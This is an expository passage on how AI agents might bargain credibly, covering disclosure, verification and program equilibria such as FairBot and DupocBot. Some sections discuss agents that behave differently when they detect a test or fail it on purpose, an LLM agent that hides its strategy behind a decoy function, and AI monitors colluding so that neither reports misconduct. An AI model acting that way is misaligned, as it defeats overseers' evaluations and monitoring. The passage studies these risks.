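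In Grossman's example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples and may label them vaguely but not falsely. If the seller writes "at least six apples", buyers conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and got a higher price. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

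Economists call this argument unraveling. Suppose everyone knows that agent 2's worth is 6 and that agent 1's is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4. The robots apply the equal-gains rule to agent 2's best estimate of agent 1's worth. If agent 1 never disclosed anything, the estimate would be 3 and the deal p = 7/8. With a true worth of 2.5, agent 1 would gain nothing from that deal, but by certifying its worth it would get p = 15/16 and gain 1/4. So agent 1 discloses whenever its worth is below 3. Agent 2's estimate when agent 1 stays silent then rises to 3.5, which gives agent 1 a reason to disclose any worth between 3 and 3.5 too. This continues until silence implies a worth of 4.

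Milgrom's proof is shorter. In equilibrium, a seller's report never leads the buyer to underestimate quality, because the seller could prove the exact quality instead. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either.

The argument has several premises, and two bargaining agents could easily fail to meet them:

- Someone can verify the claims. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a claim that a product will "make the buyer happy", which a third party can't easily check. An agent's worth for a goal seems closer to the happiness than to the oranges.
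- The evidence is precise enough. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) points out that unraveling breaks down when some senders have no message that separates them from all others. If the auditor could only certify whether agent 1's worth was above or below 3, a worth of 2.1 would look the same as one of 2.9.
- Disclosure is free. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains, a cost leads senders below some threshold to stay silent.
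- The other agent knows that the evidence exists. Otherwise silence might only mean that there is nothing to show. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- The other agent can take in all the evidence. If the buyer can absorb only some of the facts, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones.

The other agent also has to doubt the right things. Scepticism about silence does not harm an honest agent that can prove its claims, but if it cannot prove them, others may doubt its honest statements too. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one AI agent knows which room is deadly and can warn three others. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, about half of the other agents voiced doubts about the warnings. Of those, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the rest. This is only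 a correlation, but it suggests how much a certificate might help an honest agent.

### When proof gives away the surplus

Unraveling also requires that an agent gain by revealing its private information. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) points out that this condition fails in many negotiations. If a buyer proves what an item is worth to her and the seller then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, he will charge her exactly that amount, so she gains nothing from the trade.

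The robots face the same problem if agent 2 can make one final offer. If agent 1 proves its exact worth, agent 2 makes an offer that leaves it with no gain. For a worth of 3, that offer is p = 3/4. If agent 1 stays silent, agent 2's best offer is also p = 3/4, under which agent 1 gives up 3 in expectation. Agent 1 gains 1 if its worth is 4, but if its worth is 2.8, it refuses and the robots lose a surplus of 0.8.

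A vague certificate can do better than silence or full proof. Suppose agent 1 certifies "at most 3" whenever that is true. Agent 2's best response is to offer p = 7/8, at an expected cost to agent 1 of 2.5. If the worth is 2.8, agent 1 now gains 0.3 and agent 2 gains 0.5. If agent 1 can't certify this, agent 2 still offers p = 3/4, so neither agent is worse off.

But agent 2 might take "at most 3" to mean exactly 3 and offer p = 3/4. Agent 1 would then have no reason to certify anything, and the outcome would be the same as without certification. Both patterns are equilibria. Ali and colleagues prove that such negotiations typically have a similar variety of equilibria. Suppose agent 1 committed, before learning its worth, to a rule for what agent 2 would find out. Whatever payoffs could result, voluntary disclosure has an equilibrium with almost exactly the same ones. The availability of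 proof therefore doesn't determine how much agent 2 will learn.

### Disclosure that depends on the other agent's program

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers agents that hold back proof because the other side could exploit it. In its example, country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2 but does not know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could let inspectors check, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack there. Without inspectors, country 1 would not risk such an attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out even when its army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it offers less than a strong country 2 will accept, and they go to war.

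It is hard to verify how much an outcome is worth to each robot. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each agent disclose its private information only if the other has committed to using it as agreed.

In their model, each agent has private information, called its type. Once it knows its type, it submits a commitment device that can respond to the other agent's device. The device determines whether the agent discloses its type and what action it takes. The action can depend on what the other agent discloses and on a public random signal, such as the robots' lottery. An agent can withhold its type but can't disclose a false one.

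The main theorem is about payoffs that meet two conditions:

- Feasibility: some joint policy, which may depend on both types and on the random signal, produces the payoffs.
- Interim individual rationality: each agent, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could get if the other agent did its worst to it without revealing its own type.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the agents can reach any such payoffs in equilibrium, and that every equilibrium has payoffs of this kind. Each equilibrium device checks whether the other agent's device is the expected one. If it is, the device discloses its own agent's type and plays the agreed part. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other agent. An agent that submits a different device therefore learns nothing and faces a punishment that, by the second condition, leaves it no better off.

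The robots could agree to disclose their worths, use the equal-gains rule and make no deal if the surplus is negative. The punishment is to refuse a deal, which leaves both with zero. Since neither robot ever loses from the agreed plan, the theorem applies. In the previous section's example with two private worths, the robots made a deal only if the worths totaled at least 8.5. With conditional disclosure, they can make one whenever the total is at least 8. This doesn't contradict the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers agents that can misreport their worths.

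The theorem shows that the fair deal can be an equilibrium, but it shows the same for a deal at p = 3/4 that gives agent 2 the whole surplus, and for plans that waste some of the surplus. The robots still have to agree on which plan their devices should carry out, and DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that failing to agree could prevent cooperation.

They also give a version that uses computer programs. Each program runs the other to see whether it would disclose and cooperate, rather than checking for an exact match. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally, so that the programs don't simulate each other forever. An agent that submits a different program might exploit this, but its expected gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

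An agent's source code may reveal its private information before the agent has decided to disclose anything. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other's code but can only report what the devices would do. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an ideal that no present AI system or human institution meets. The ideal also assumes that a willing agent can prove its type. Conditional disclosure gives agent 1 a reason to show a certificate of its worth, but someone must still be able to issue that certificate.

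### Testing an objective through choices

An auditor might base a certificate on how the agent behaves. In *Value Alignment Verification*, an early formal treatment of such tests, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a test, like a driving test, that would show whether any given robot shares a human's values. They treat values as a reward function, which scores each state of the environment. A robot is aligned with the tester if its behaviour is the best possible under the tester's reward function.

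The exact tests assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally under its own reward function. They also assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, so only the weights can differ.

One of their examples is an island on a grid. The tester's reward is +50 for reaching the green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue cell, which is water. The test works as follows:

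1. In every state, compare the tester's best action with each worse one. Each comparison gives a list of differences in how much of each feature the robot would expect to encounter afterwards.
2. Collect these lists as the rows of a matrix Δ. If the robot's weights are w′, the robot agrees with the tester on every comparison when all the entries of Δw′ are positive.
3. Discard the comparisons that follow from others.

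Brown and colleagues prove that a robot that passes the test is aligned. On the island, the tester only needs to ask whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more white cells, and whether it prefers white cells to water. The tester could also ask for the weights directly, or ask for the robot's reward in a few states and calculate the weights from the answers. With k features, the tester needs to ask about at most k states.

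In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues built approximate tests from a person's stated preferences between pairs of drives. With simulated preferences, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot test based on real human preferences was 72% accurate.

Agent 2 could test whether agent 1 acts as if the objective it has declared were its real one. Two bargaining agents already know that their objectives differ, so agent 1 would fail a test of whether it shares agent 2's objective.

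It is hard to infer what an agent wants from what it does, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Brown and colleagues cite a result by Ng and Russell (2000) that infinitely many reward functions can share an optimal policy. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the robot does, and if every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal. This hardly matters for the driving test, because a robot that passes behaves well whichever of the remaining reward functions it has, but it matters a lot for bargaining. Agent 1, alone at the table, would do two operations to get the white block into slot 2 whether its goal was worth 3, 4 or 100.

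To learn the worth of agent 1's goal, agent 2 needs to ask about choices where agent 1's answer depends on that worth. For example, agent 1 would accept an expected cost of 3.5 to reach the goal if the goal were worth 4, but not if it were worth 3. If agent 2 knows that the worth is between 2 and 4, each such question can halve the range, and ten honest answers can narrow it to a width of about 0.002.

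If the tester can only observe actions, the evidence is weaker. A robot might choose at random among several actions, so it may act correctly once and not the next time. Brown and colleagues therefore regard exact verification as impossible in this case and use rules of thumb to choose which states to test. The most accurate rule, which tests actions along especially informative paths, was nearly perfect in their grid environments.

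### Agents that recognise a test

These methods assume that an agent makes the same choices in a test as it would elsewhere, but an agent can lie in a test to hide what it wants. Suppose agent 1's worth is 4 and it wants to pass for an agent with a worth of 3. When agent 2 asks whether it would bear a cost of 3.5, agent 1 says no, and it loses nothing by lying if the question is hypothetical.

Agent 2 could make the offer real by applying it to a separate job of the same kind. Agent 1 would then lose half a unit by refusing. By lying, it would later get p = 7/8 instead of 3/4, which is also worth half a unit, so it would only break even if one deal followed. If two deals followed, it would gain by failing the test on purpose. A real offer therefore helps only if agent 1 would lose more by refusing it than it would gain from the lie across all the deals that depend on the result.

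Agent 1 knows that its answer in the test will affect later deals, so it rationally takes those deals into account, and its choice differs from the one its reward function would favour in the test environment alone. Asking more questions does not help, because an agent that acts on its declared objective whenever it detects a test, and on its real objective at all other times, will produce the same test results as an honest agent.

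The strongest result in *Value Alignment Verification* seems especially vulnerable to this. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and rewards by building just two and reading the agent's entire policy in each. But an agent could probably tell a specially built environment from an ordinary negotiation.

One response is to make tests indistinguishable from real interactions. DiGiovanni and Clifton had to do this for their programs, which simulate each other, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Their programs share random numbers for each level of simulation but aren't told which level is which. Hiding this is feasible when the designer controls all of a program's input, but it is much harder when an agent has access to messages,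 files and the internet, any of which might reveal that an interaction is a test.

Another response is to treat small real deals as tests for larger ones. Because these deals are real, Agent 1 has no staged test to detect, but it can still behave honestly while little is at stake and wait for a deal worth cheating on.

### Looking inside the agent

Inspection has one clear advantage over testing, because any rule an agent has for behaving differently in tests is somewhere in the system even when nothing triggers it.

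An inspector can simply read an explicit utility function, but in a trained neural network the task has more steps:

- find the part of the network that ranks outcomes
- show that this part determines what the agent chooses
- rule out that some other part takes over in situations the inspector has not tried

Finding the declared objective in agent 1's network does not prove that the agent has that objective, because an agent pretending to have a worth of 3 also needs to represent that worth. An inspector gets better evidence by changing the representation and seeing whether the agent's choices change, but this evidence covers only the situations tested. Even without being able to read agent 1's real objective, an inspector might find a component that responds to signs of a test and alters the agent's choices. Agent 2 would then have good reason to doubt earlier test results.

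In the forum argument mentioned at the start, about AIs that merge into a joint successor, the agents only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their utility functions, without writing the functions down. But to set the weights on the two functions, they would probably have to look inside the networks rather than treat them as black boxes.

The agents could remove arbitrary differences in scale without looking inside the networks, by rescaling each network's outputs so that no deal scores 0 and the best deal scores 1. But outputs alone can't show that the network agent 1 submits is the one that guides its own choices. Agent 1 could build a network for the negotiation to overstate how good no deal would be for it, and the weights would then depend on the same kind of lie as before.

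An agent's utility function may also be too entangled with the rest of its network to isolate. The forum reply is that AIs with separable utility functions might be nearly as capable as the others, and would outcompete them because they could merge and coordinate better. This is a guess about how much capability an AI loses by having a separable utility function and how much it gains by merging.

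If separable designs were cheap and available to everyone, the unraveling argument would apply, and Agent 2 could assume that a partner with an unreadable network had something to hide. But if developers often can't find the objectives in their own systems, Agent 2 can't tell an agent that hides its objective from one that has no way to show it. This kind of uncertainty is one of the things that stop unraveling. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that separately trained agents may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

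### How much two honest agents would have to say

Two agents with many objectives might need a long conversation even if both are fully honest. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves lower bounds on the length of such a conversation. In its model, N agents consider M objectives, each a function that scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information about the state, and they exchange messages.

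Two agents agree on an objective if the scores they expect for it differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. They can agree in this sense without wanting the same things or having accepted a deal. For example, if the objective is agent 1's gain from a particular clause in a negotiation, agreement means that agent 2's estimate of that gain is close to agent 1's own.

Nayebi's most general result is that in some cases, any method of reaching agreement on all M objectives needs at least on the order of

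M N² log(1/ε)

bits. With two agents, N² is just 4, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives and only slowly with precision. For 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, M log₂(1/ε) is about 6,600. Unless the constant factors are enormous, that is a very short conversation for a computer.

A second bound is much larger, but it covers only some conversations. It assumes that each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. The agents also have to begin by working out a common prior, which is a shared set of starting beliefs, and there are conditions on what they know at the outset. In the worst case, they then need on the order of

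M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where D is the smallest number of possible states for any objective and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If a state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, D is over a billion. With ν = 0.1, Dν is then more than 100 million for each objective. So the complexity of the world on which the objectives depend can matter much more to two agents than the number of objectives.

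Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives instead. Two agents could similarly limit a deal to a few clauses whose effects depend on few facts. The robots' case is simple because each has only one number to convey. But Nayebi's bounds assume rational agents with unlimited computing power and reliable messages, and Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder.

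## Agents that read each other's programs before acting

Even if agent 2 knows exactly what agent 1 wants, it still has to find out whether agent 1 will do its part. At p = 7/8, agent 1 draws the heavy role one time in eight, and it would then do better to walk away. Hume's farmers had no answer to this kind of problem. Two computer programs may have one, because each can read the other before it acts. Suppose for now that the program each agent shows is the one it really runs. (Faked source code is a separate problem.)

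In a simpler example than moving blocks, each agent has a job that the other could help with. Helping takes the helper 1 unit of work and saves the other agent 3. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither helps, each gains 0. If only one helps, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. Whatever the other does, each agent is better off by 1 if it doesn't help. So neither helps, although both would prefer that both did. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and refusing "defecting".

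### Programs that cooperate with copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each agent submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and then acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither agent would gain by replacing only its own program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to Howard (1988) and its further formalisation to Tennenholtz.

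Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both agents submit it, the texts match, so both cooperate and each gains 2. If agent 1 submits anything else, agent 2's program defects and agent 1 gains at most 0. Neither agent can do better by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

In the ordinary game, agent 1 can switch to defecting without affecting what agent 2 does, but in the program game, the switch changes the text of agent 1's program, which agent 2's program reads and responds to. The method needs very little computing. Comparing two texts always finishes, and Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops, so every program in it halts.

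But the equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the programs breaks it. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. Two developers who wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly choose different variable names, and their programs would also defect. The agents therefore need to agree on an exact text beforehand. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

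### Programs that look for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. A 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, produced such a design, published as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard example, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. FairBot looks for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The system can express statements about programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number.

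Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Without the theorem, mutual defection would seem just as consistent, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and both proof searches could fail.

Here □P means "P is provable". By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P. A system that proved □P → P for every P would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. This is surprising, because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds like something a reliable system should accept for every P.

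The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". The logician Kurt Gödel developed a technique for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. A computer can check a proof of L mechanically, so the system can also prove that L is provable.
3. From these two steps, if L is provable, then P is provable.
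4. By assumption, the system can prove □P → P. So it can prove that if L is provable, then P.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
6. The system can therefore prove that L is provable, and from step 4 it follows that P.

Suppose programs 1 and 2 are FairBots written by different developers. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, let B be the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1, and let P be "A and B".

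1. Suppose P is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
2. Program 1 looks for a proof of B, so it finds one and cooperates. Program 2 does the same with A.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the definitions of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Proofs of A and B therefore exist, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

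The argument still works if the two programs' texts differ, for example by a comment, as long as the system can prove what each program does.

FairBot in this form might search forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that always stops. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches all proofs of up to k symbols, cooperates if one shows that the other program cooperates, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The proof is about a search through all proofs of up to k symbols, but it can mention k without replaying that search. Writing k down takes about log k symbols, so for large k the proof fits within the limit.

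No program can exploit DupocBot. The formal system proves only true statements, so DupocBot cooperates only when the other program does too. An agent facing it can therefore get a payoff of at most 2, which it gets by also submitting DupocBot, so two DupocBots form a program equilibrium.

The drawback is that the number of possible proofs to search grows exponentially with k, and Duclaux and colleagues call running the search impractical. They work out what DupocBot would do by proving theorems about it, without running it. To use this method today, an agent would need a much faster way to find the right proof.

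### Programs that run each other

A program could also find out what the other one does by running it. If both programs do this, program 1 runs program 2, which runs program 1, and so on without end.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the regress with a random stop. With a small probability ε, its proposed program cooperates without running the other agent's program. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own source code as the input, and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, each level has a probability ε of being the last. With ε = 1%, a run involves 99 simulations on average, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The program at the deepest level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both agents always cooperate.

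To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose agent 1 submits some other program, which cooperates with probability q. Agent 2's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Agent 1 receives 3 whenever agent 2 cooperates and pays 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so its expected gain is

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

For any ε below 2/3, this is largest at q = 1. A program that always defects gains only 3ε, or 0.03 when ε is 1%.

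Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The simulation replaces the previous round, so agents that meet only once can use the same strategy. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) adds that simulation treats programs the same if they act the same way, and is more practical than searching for proofs. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs for conditional disclosure use the same random stop. Both methods fail if a program can tell that it is in a simulation and behaves differently there.

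Simulation also supports fewer arrangements than copying does. Oesterheld's design does not generally work for three or more agents, and with two it reaches only a limited range of equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends it to reach many more. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain everything that Tennenholtz's programs can, but no simulation-based programs can do so without one.

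### What no program can check

Agent 2 cannot have a test that correctly reports, for every program, whether it will cooperate. If such a test existed, agent 1 could write a program that runs the test on itself and does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the test would be wrong about that program. Lin and colleagues cite the general result, Rice's theorem, which rules out such a test for any property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none do.

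This is a limited problem, because agent 2 doesn't need an answer for every program. FairBot and DupocBot cooperate when they find a proof and defect otherwise. They never cooperate with a program that would break its word, although they sometimes turn down one that would have kept it. Agent 1 wants the deal too, so it has a reason to submit a program whose behaviour is easy to prove. It could avoid loops, set a fixed time limit, or attach a proof for agent 2 to check, which takes far less work than finding one. For the robots, a short list of moves for each result of the lottery would be enough.

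Programs are harder to analyse when nobody wrote them to be checked. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open tournament in 2013 in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code worked so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random. Neural networks are even harder to analyse. Lin and colleagues argue that another agent cannot interpret a network's millions of parameters, and they propose that agents express their policies as readable code instead.

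A limit on proof length doesn't remove the difficulty either. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program, AntiBot, that searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because a proof that it defects would make it cooperate, and the proof system proves only true statements. So AntiBot defects, and no proof of this fits within k symbols. A longer proof exists, because one can list every candidate proof of up to k symbols and check that none proves that AntiBot defects.

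### DupocBot against CupodBot

DupocBot defects when it is in doubt. CupodBot, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", does the reverse: it cooperates unless it finds a proof of up to k symbols that the other program defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when the two meet. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a particular formal system, which consists of Peano arithmetic and one axiom about the two actions. The argument relies on symmetry:

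1. The system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as two interchangeable symbols. If we swap them throughout a proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping them in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and swapping them in CupodBot's code produces DupocBot.
3. So whatever one program does to the other, the other does the opposite. Exactly one of them cooperates.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so the one that cooperates must be CupodBot.

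When both programs have the same limit k, DupocBot gains 3 and CupodBot loses 1, however large k is. An agent that cooperates unless it proves its partner will defect can therefore lose to one that defects unless it proves its partner will cooperate, even when both are equally good at finding proofs.

Arguments like this are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote the whole framework in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this matters little for reliability because the core program accepts only valid proofs. People still have to check that the definitions mean what they should, but the framework adds only ten definitions to an existing library of logic.

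The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown, such as CupodTrollBot against DupocBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot, so it would cooperate with DupocBot, and DupocBot ought to cooperate in return. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails to show that it is facing CupodBot, and nobody knows whether a proof of that failure fits within DupocBot's limit. For the two pairings of this kind in their main experiments, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proof doesn't fit, then repeat the analysis assuming that it does.

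### Seeing only part of the other program

Real agents will often know only some things about each other's programs. For example, they might know that they come from the same company, or be able to ask each other test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code.

They first prove that neither robot helps if an agent can always change what its program does without changing what the other agent observes. The stable outcomes (without randomisation between programs) are then the same as in the ordinary game. Black-box tests are an example. If agent 2 sees only how agent 1's program responds to certain inputs, agent 1 can defect on all the others. This is the problem of agents that recognise a test. Partial knowledge of a program therefore helps only if no defecting program would also fit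 it.

Their experiments use eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, with the same payoffs as the robots' helping game. Each program determines which of the eight it would cooperate with if the other program's identity were known. It then adds up the probabilities that it is facing each of those programs, and cooperates if the total is at least its level of caution, for example 0.8. The probabilities depend on signals that reflect how similar two programs are, either in behaviour or in code. Duclaux and colleagues define transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes, and they vary it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

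At full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both agents always cooperate, in another both always defect, and in the third they cooperate with each other 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both agents choose DupocBot at least one time in nine. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All the populations they sampled ended in full cooperation.

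When programs are only partly transparent, cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. With caution at 0.5, cooperation needs a transparency of only 0.14 if signals are based on behaviour, or 0.07 if they are based on code. Programs that require certainty cooperate only at full transparency.

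These thresholds would be different for a different set of programs. On the alternative assumption about the unsettled pairings, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. More generally, two agents can probably sustain a deal without full transparency, as long as they don't demand certainty. Duclaux and colleagues also see a danger in such cooperation. If two AI systems are supposed to report each other's misconduct, cooperating means that neither does, and the more they know about each other, the more easily they can collude.

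### Language models as readers and writers

Proofs and simulations need programs in a precise form. Language models can read a program written in code, or even plain English, and judge what it will do. They can therefore handle far more programs, but their judgement can be wrong.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after they removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Weaker models depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning. Mistral Small scored 40% without it and 80% with it. Programs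 that use randomness were harder to predict. Newer models are likely to do better, but an error rate of 12 to 16% would be high for an agent deciding whether to trust a partner with something valuable.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, the model saw the opponent's program from the round before and wrote a new program of its own, and the programs could read each other's current code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. The games were a ten-move Prisoner's Dilemma and one in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that make the other player lose points.

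The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, although they and the plain score-maximisers moderately exploited the cooperative agents. In simulated evolution, the score-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. The programs there became simpler over time and read each other's code less, relying on past moves instead. Tit for tat works well in a repeated game without code reading, so these results are weaker evidence about agents that meet only once.

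One deceptive agent's program for the coin game was fully open to inspection but written to mislead. The agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to place the real decision behind a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, and to leave any mention of looking ahead out of the code. The function names might mislead someone reading the code quickly, but a proof about what the program does would not depend on them.

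Glass goes a step further and replaces the programs with short documents in plain English. In his game, one player (the dictator) has an endowment of 60 and either shares it equally or takes it all. Each player's document explains how it decides, and it may refer to the other player's document. A language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's. Utility is the logarithm of 1 plus the amount received, so sharing costs the dictator about 0.68 and gives the recipient about 3.43. Nine strategies each played both roles against every strategy, including themselves:

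| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those that share unconditionally | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the other as it would treat an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

The four strategies not shown scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions, and two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them. All the disagreements were about how to classify borderline strategies.

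When Mirror meets Mirror, the rule is as circular as FairBot's. Sharing and taking are both consistent with it, and no theorem determines which one follows. The language model chose sharing, but Glass recognises that this reflects the model's disposition rather than anything in the document, so another judge could read the same two documents and choose taking.

The game also shows that two strategies designed with good intentions can still clash. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because unconditional sharing rewards selfishness. Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition because Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, and Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry in return. When Glass simulated populations under strong selection, 80% of 2,000 random starts led to a mix that included Cooperation coalition and almost no Generous players. The other 20% led to a mix in which Chivalry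 and Generous survived and Cooperation coalition nearly died out. All remaining players share in the first mix, and nearly all do in the second. Which strategy prevails depends mainly on how common each was at the start.

The scores come from nine hand-picked strategies and one judge that applied every document faithfully. They support the claim that conditional cooperation does well when agents can read each other's strategies, but they don't show whether an agent would follow its own document.

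### What the folk theorem allows

Code reading can hold agents to bad deals as well as good ones. An agent's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. In the helping game it is 0 for both robots, since each can refuse to help but can't stop the other from refusing too. Tennenholtz's second theorem is that the payoffs agents can get in program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each agent at least its security level. Economists call such results folk theorems and had long known similar ones for repeated games.

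The proof extends the copying program. For any such outcome, both agents submit a program that checks whether the other program is identical to it. If so, the program plays its agent's part in the outcome. If not, it holds the other agent to that agent's security level. An agent that submits anything else gets no more than its security level, so it has no reason to switch. Conversely, no equilibrium can give an agent less than its security level, because the agent could submit a program that guarantees that level whatever the other program does.

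Suppose the programs make agent 2 always help, while agent 1 helps one time in three. Agent 1 then gains 3 − 1/3 = 2⅔ on average, and agent 2 gains 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0. Agent 2 does no better than if the two had never met, but it can't gain by submitting another program. The arrangement is therefore as stable as the one in which both gain 2.

The same applies to the blocks. A pair of programs can carry out the lottery at any p from 3/4 to 1, including the two ends, where one robot takes the whole surplus. (The programs need a shared random number for this. If each robot drew its role separately, both might draw the light one. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only outcomes in which the agents randomise separately, but adding a public lottery extends it to the rest.)

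Security levels can also be lower than what an agent would get without a deal. If agent 2 can scatter the blocks, agent 1's security level is −1. The programs could then enforce p = 0.6, at which agent 1 loses 0.6 and agent 2 gains 1.6. Agent 1 accepts because agent 2's program will scatter the blocks if agent 1 submits any other program. Agent 2 would lose 0.2 by scattering them, but its program would do it anyway. A human extortionist might back down at that point, so a threat in readable code can be more credible than a person's.

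Reading each other's programs therefore lets agent 2 check whether agent 1 will keep its side of the deal, which is one of agent 2's three questions. It doesn't show that the terms are fair or that agent 1 was honest about its worth.

### Writing a fairness rule into the program

A proposal from online discussions of AI cooperation, known as "Freaky Fairness", tries to fix the first of these gaps by making the program work out a fair division itself. It assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs and can pay each other. With two agents, the program works as follows:

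1. Calculate both agents' security levels and the largest total they could achieve together.
2. If the other program is an exact copy, do this agent's part to achieve that total. Then make whatever payment gives each agent its security level plus half the surplus, which is the Shapley value.
3. Otherwise, hold the other agent to its security level.

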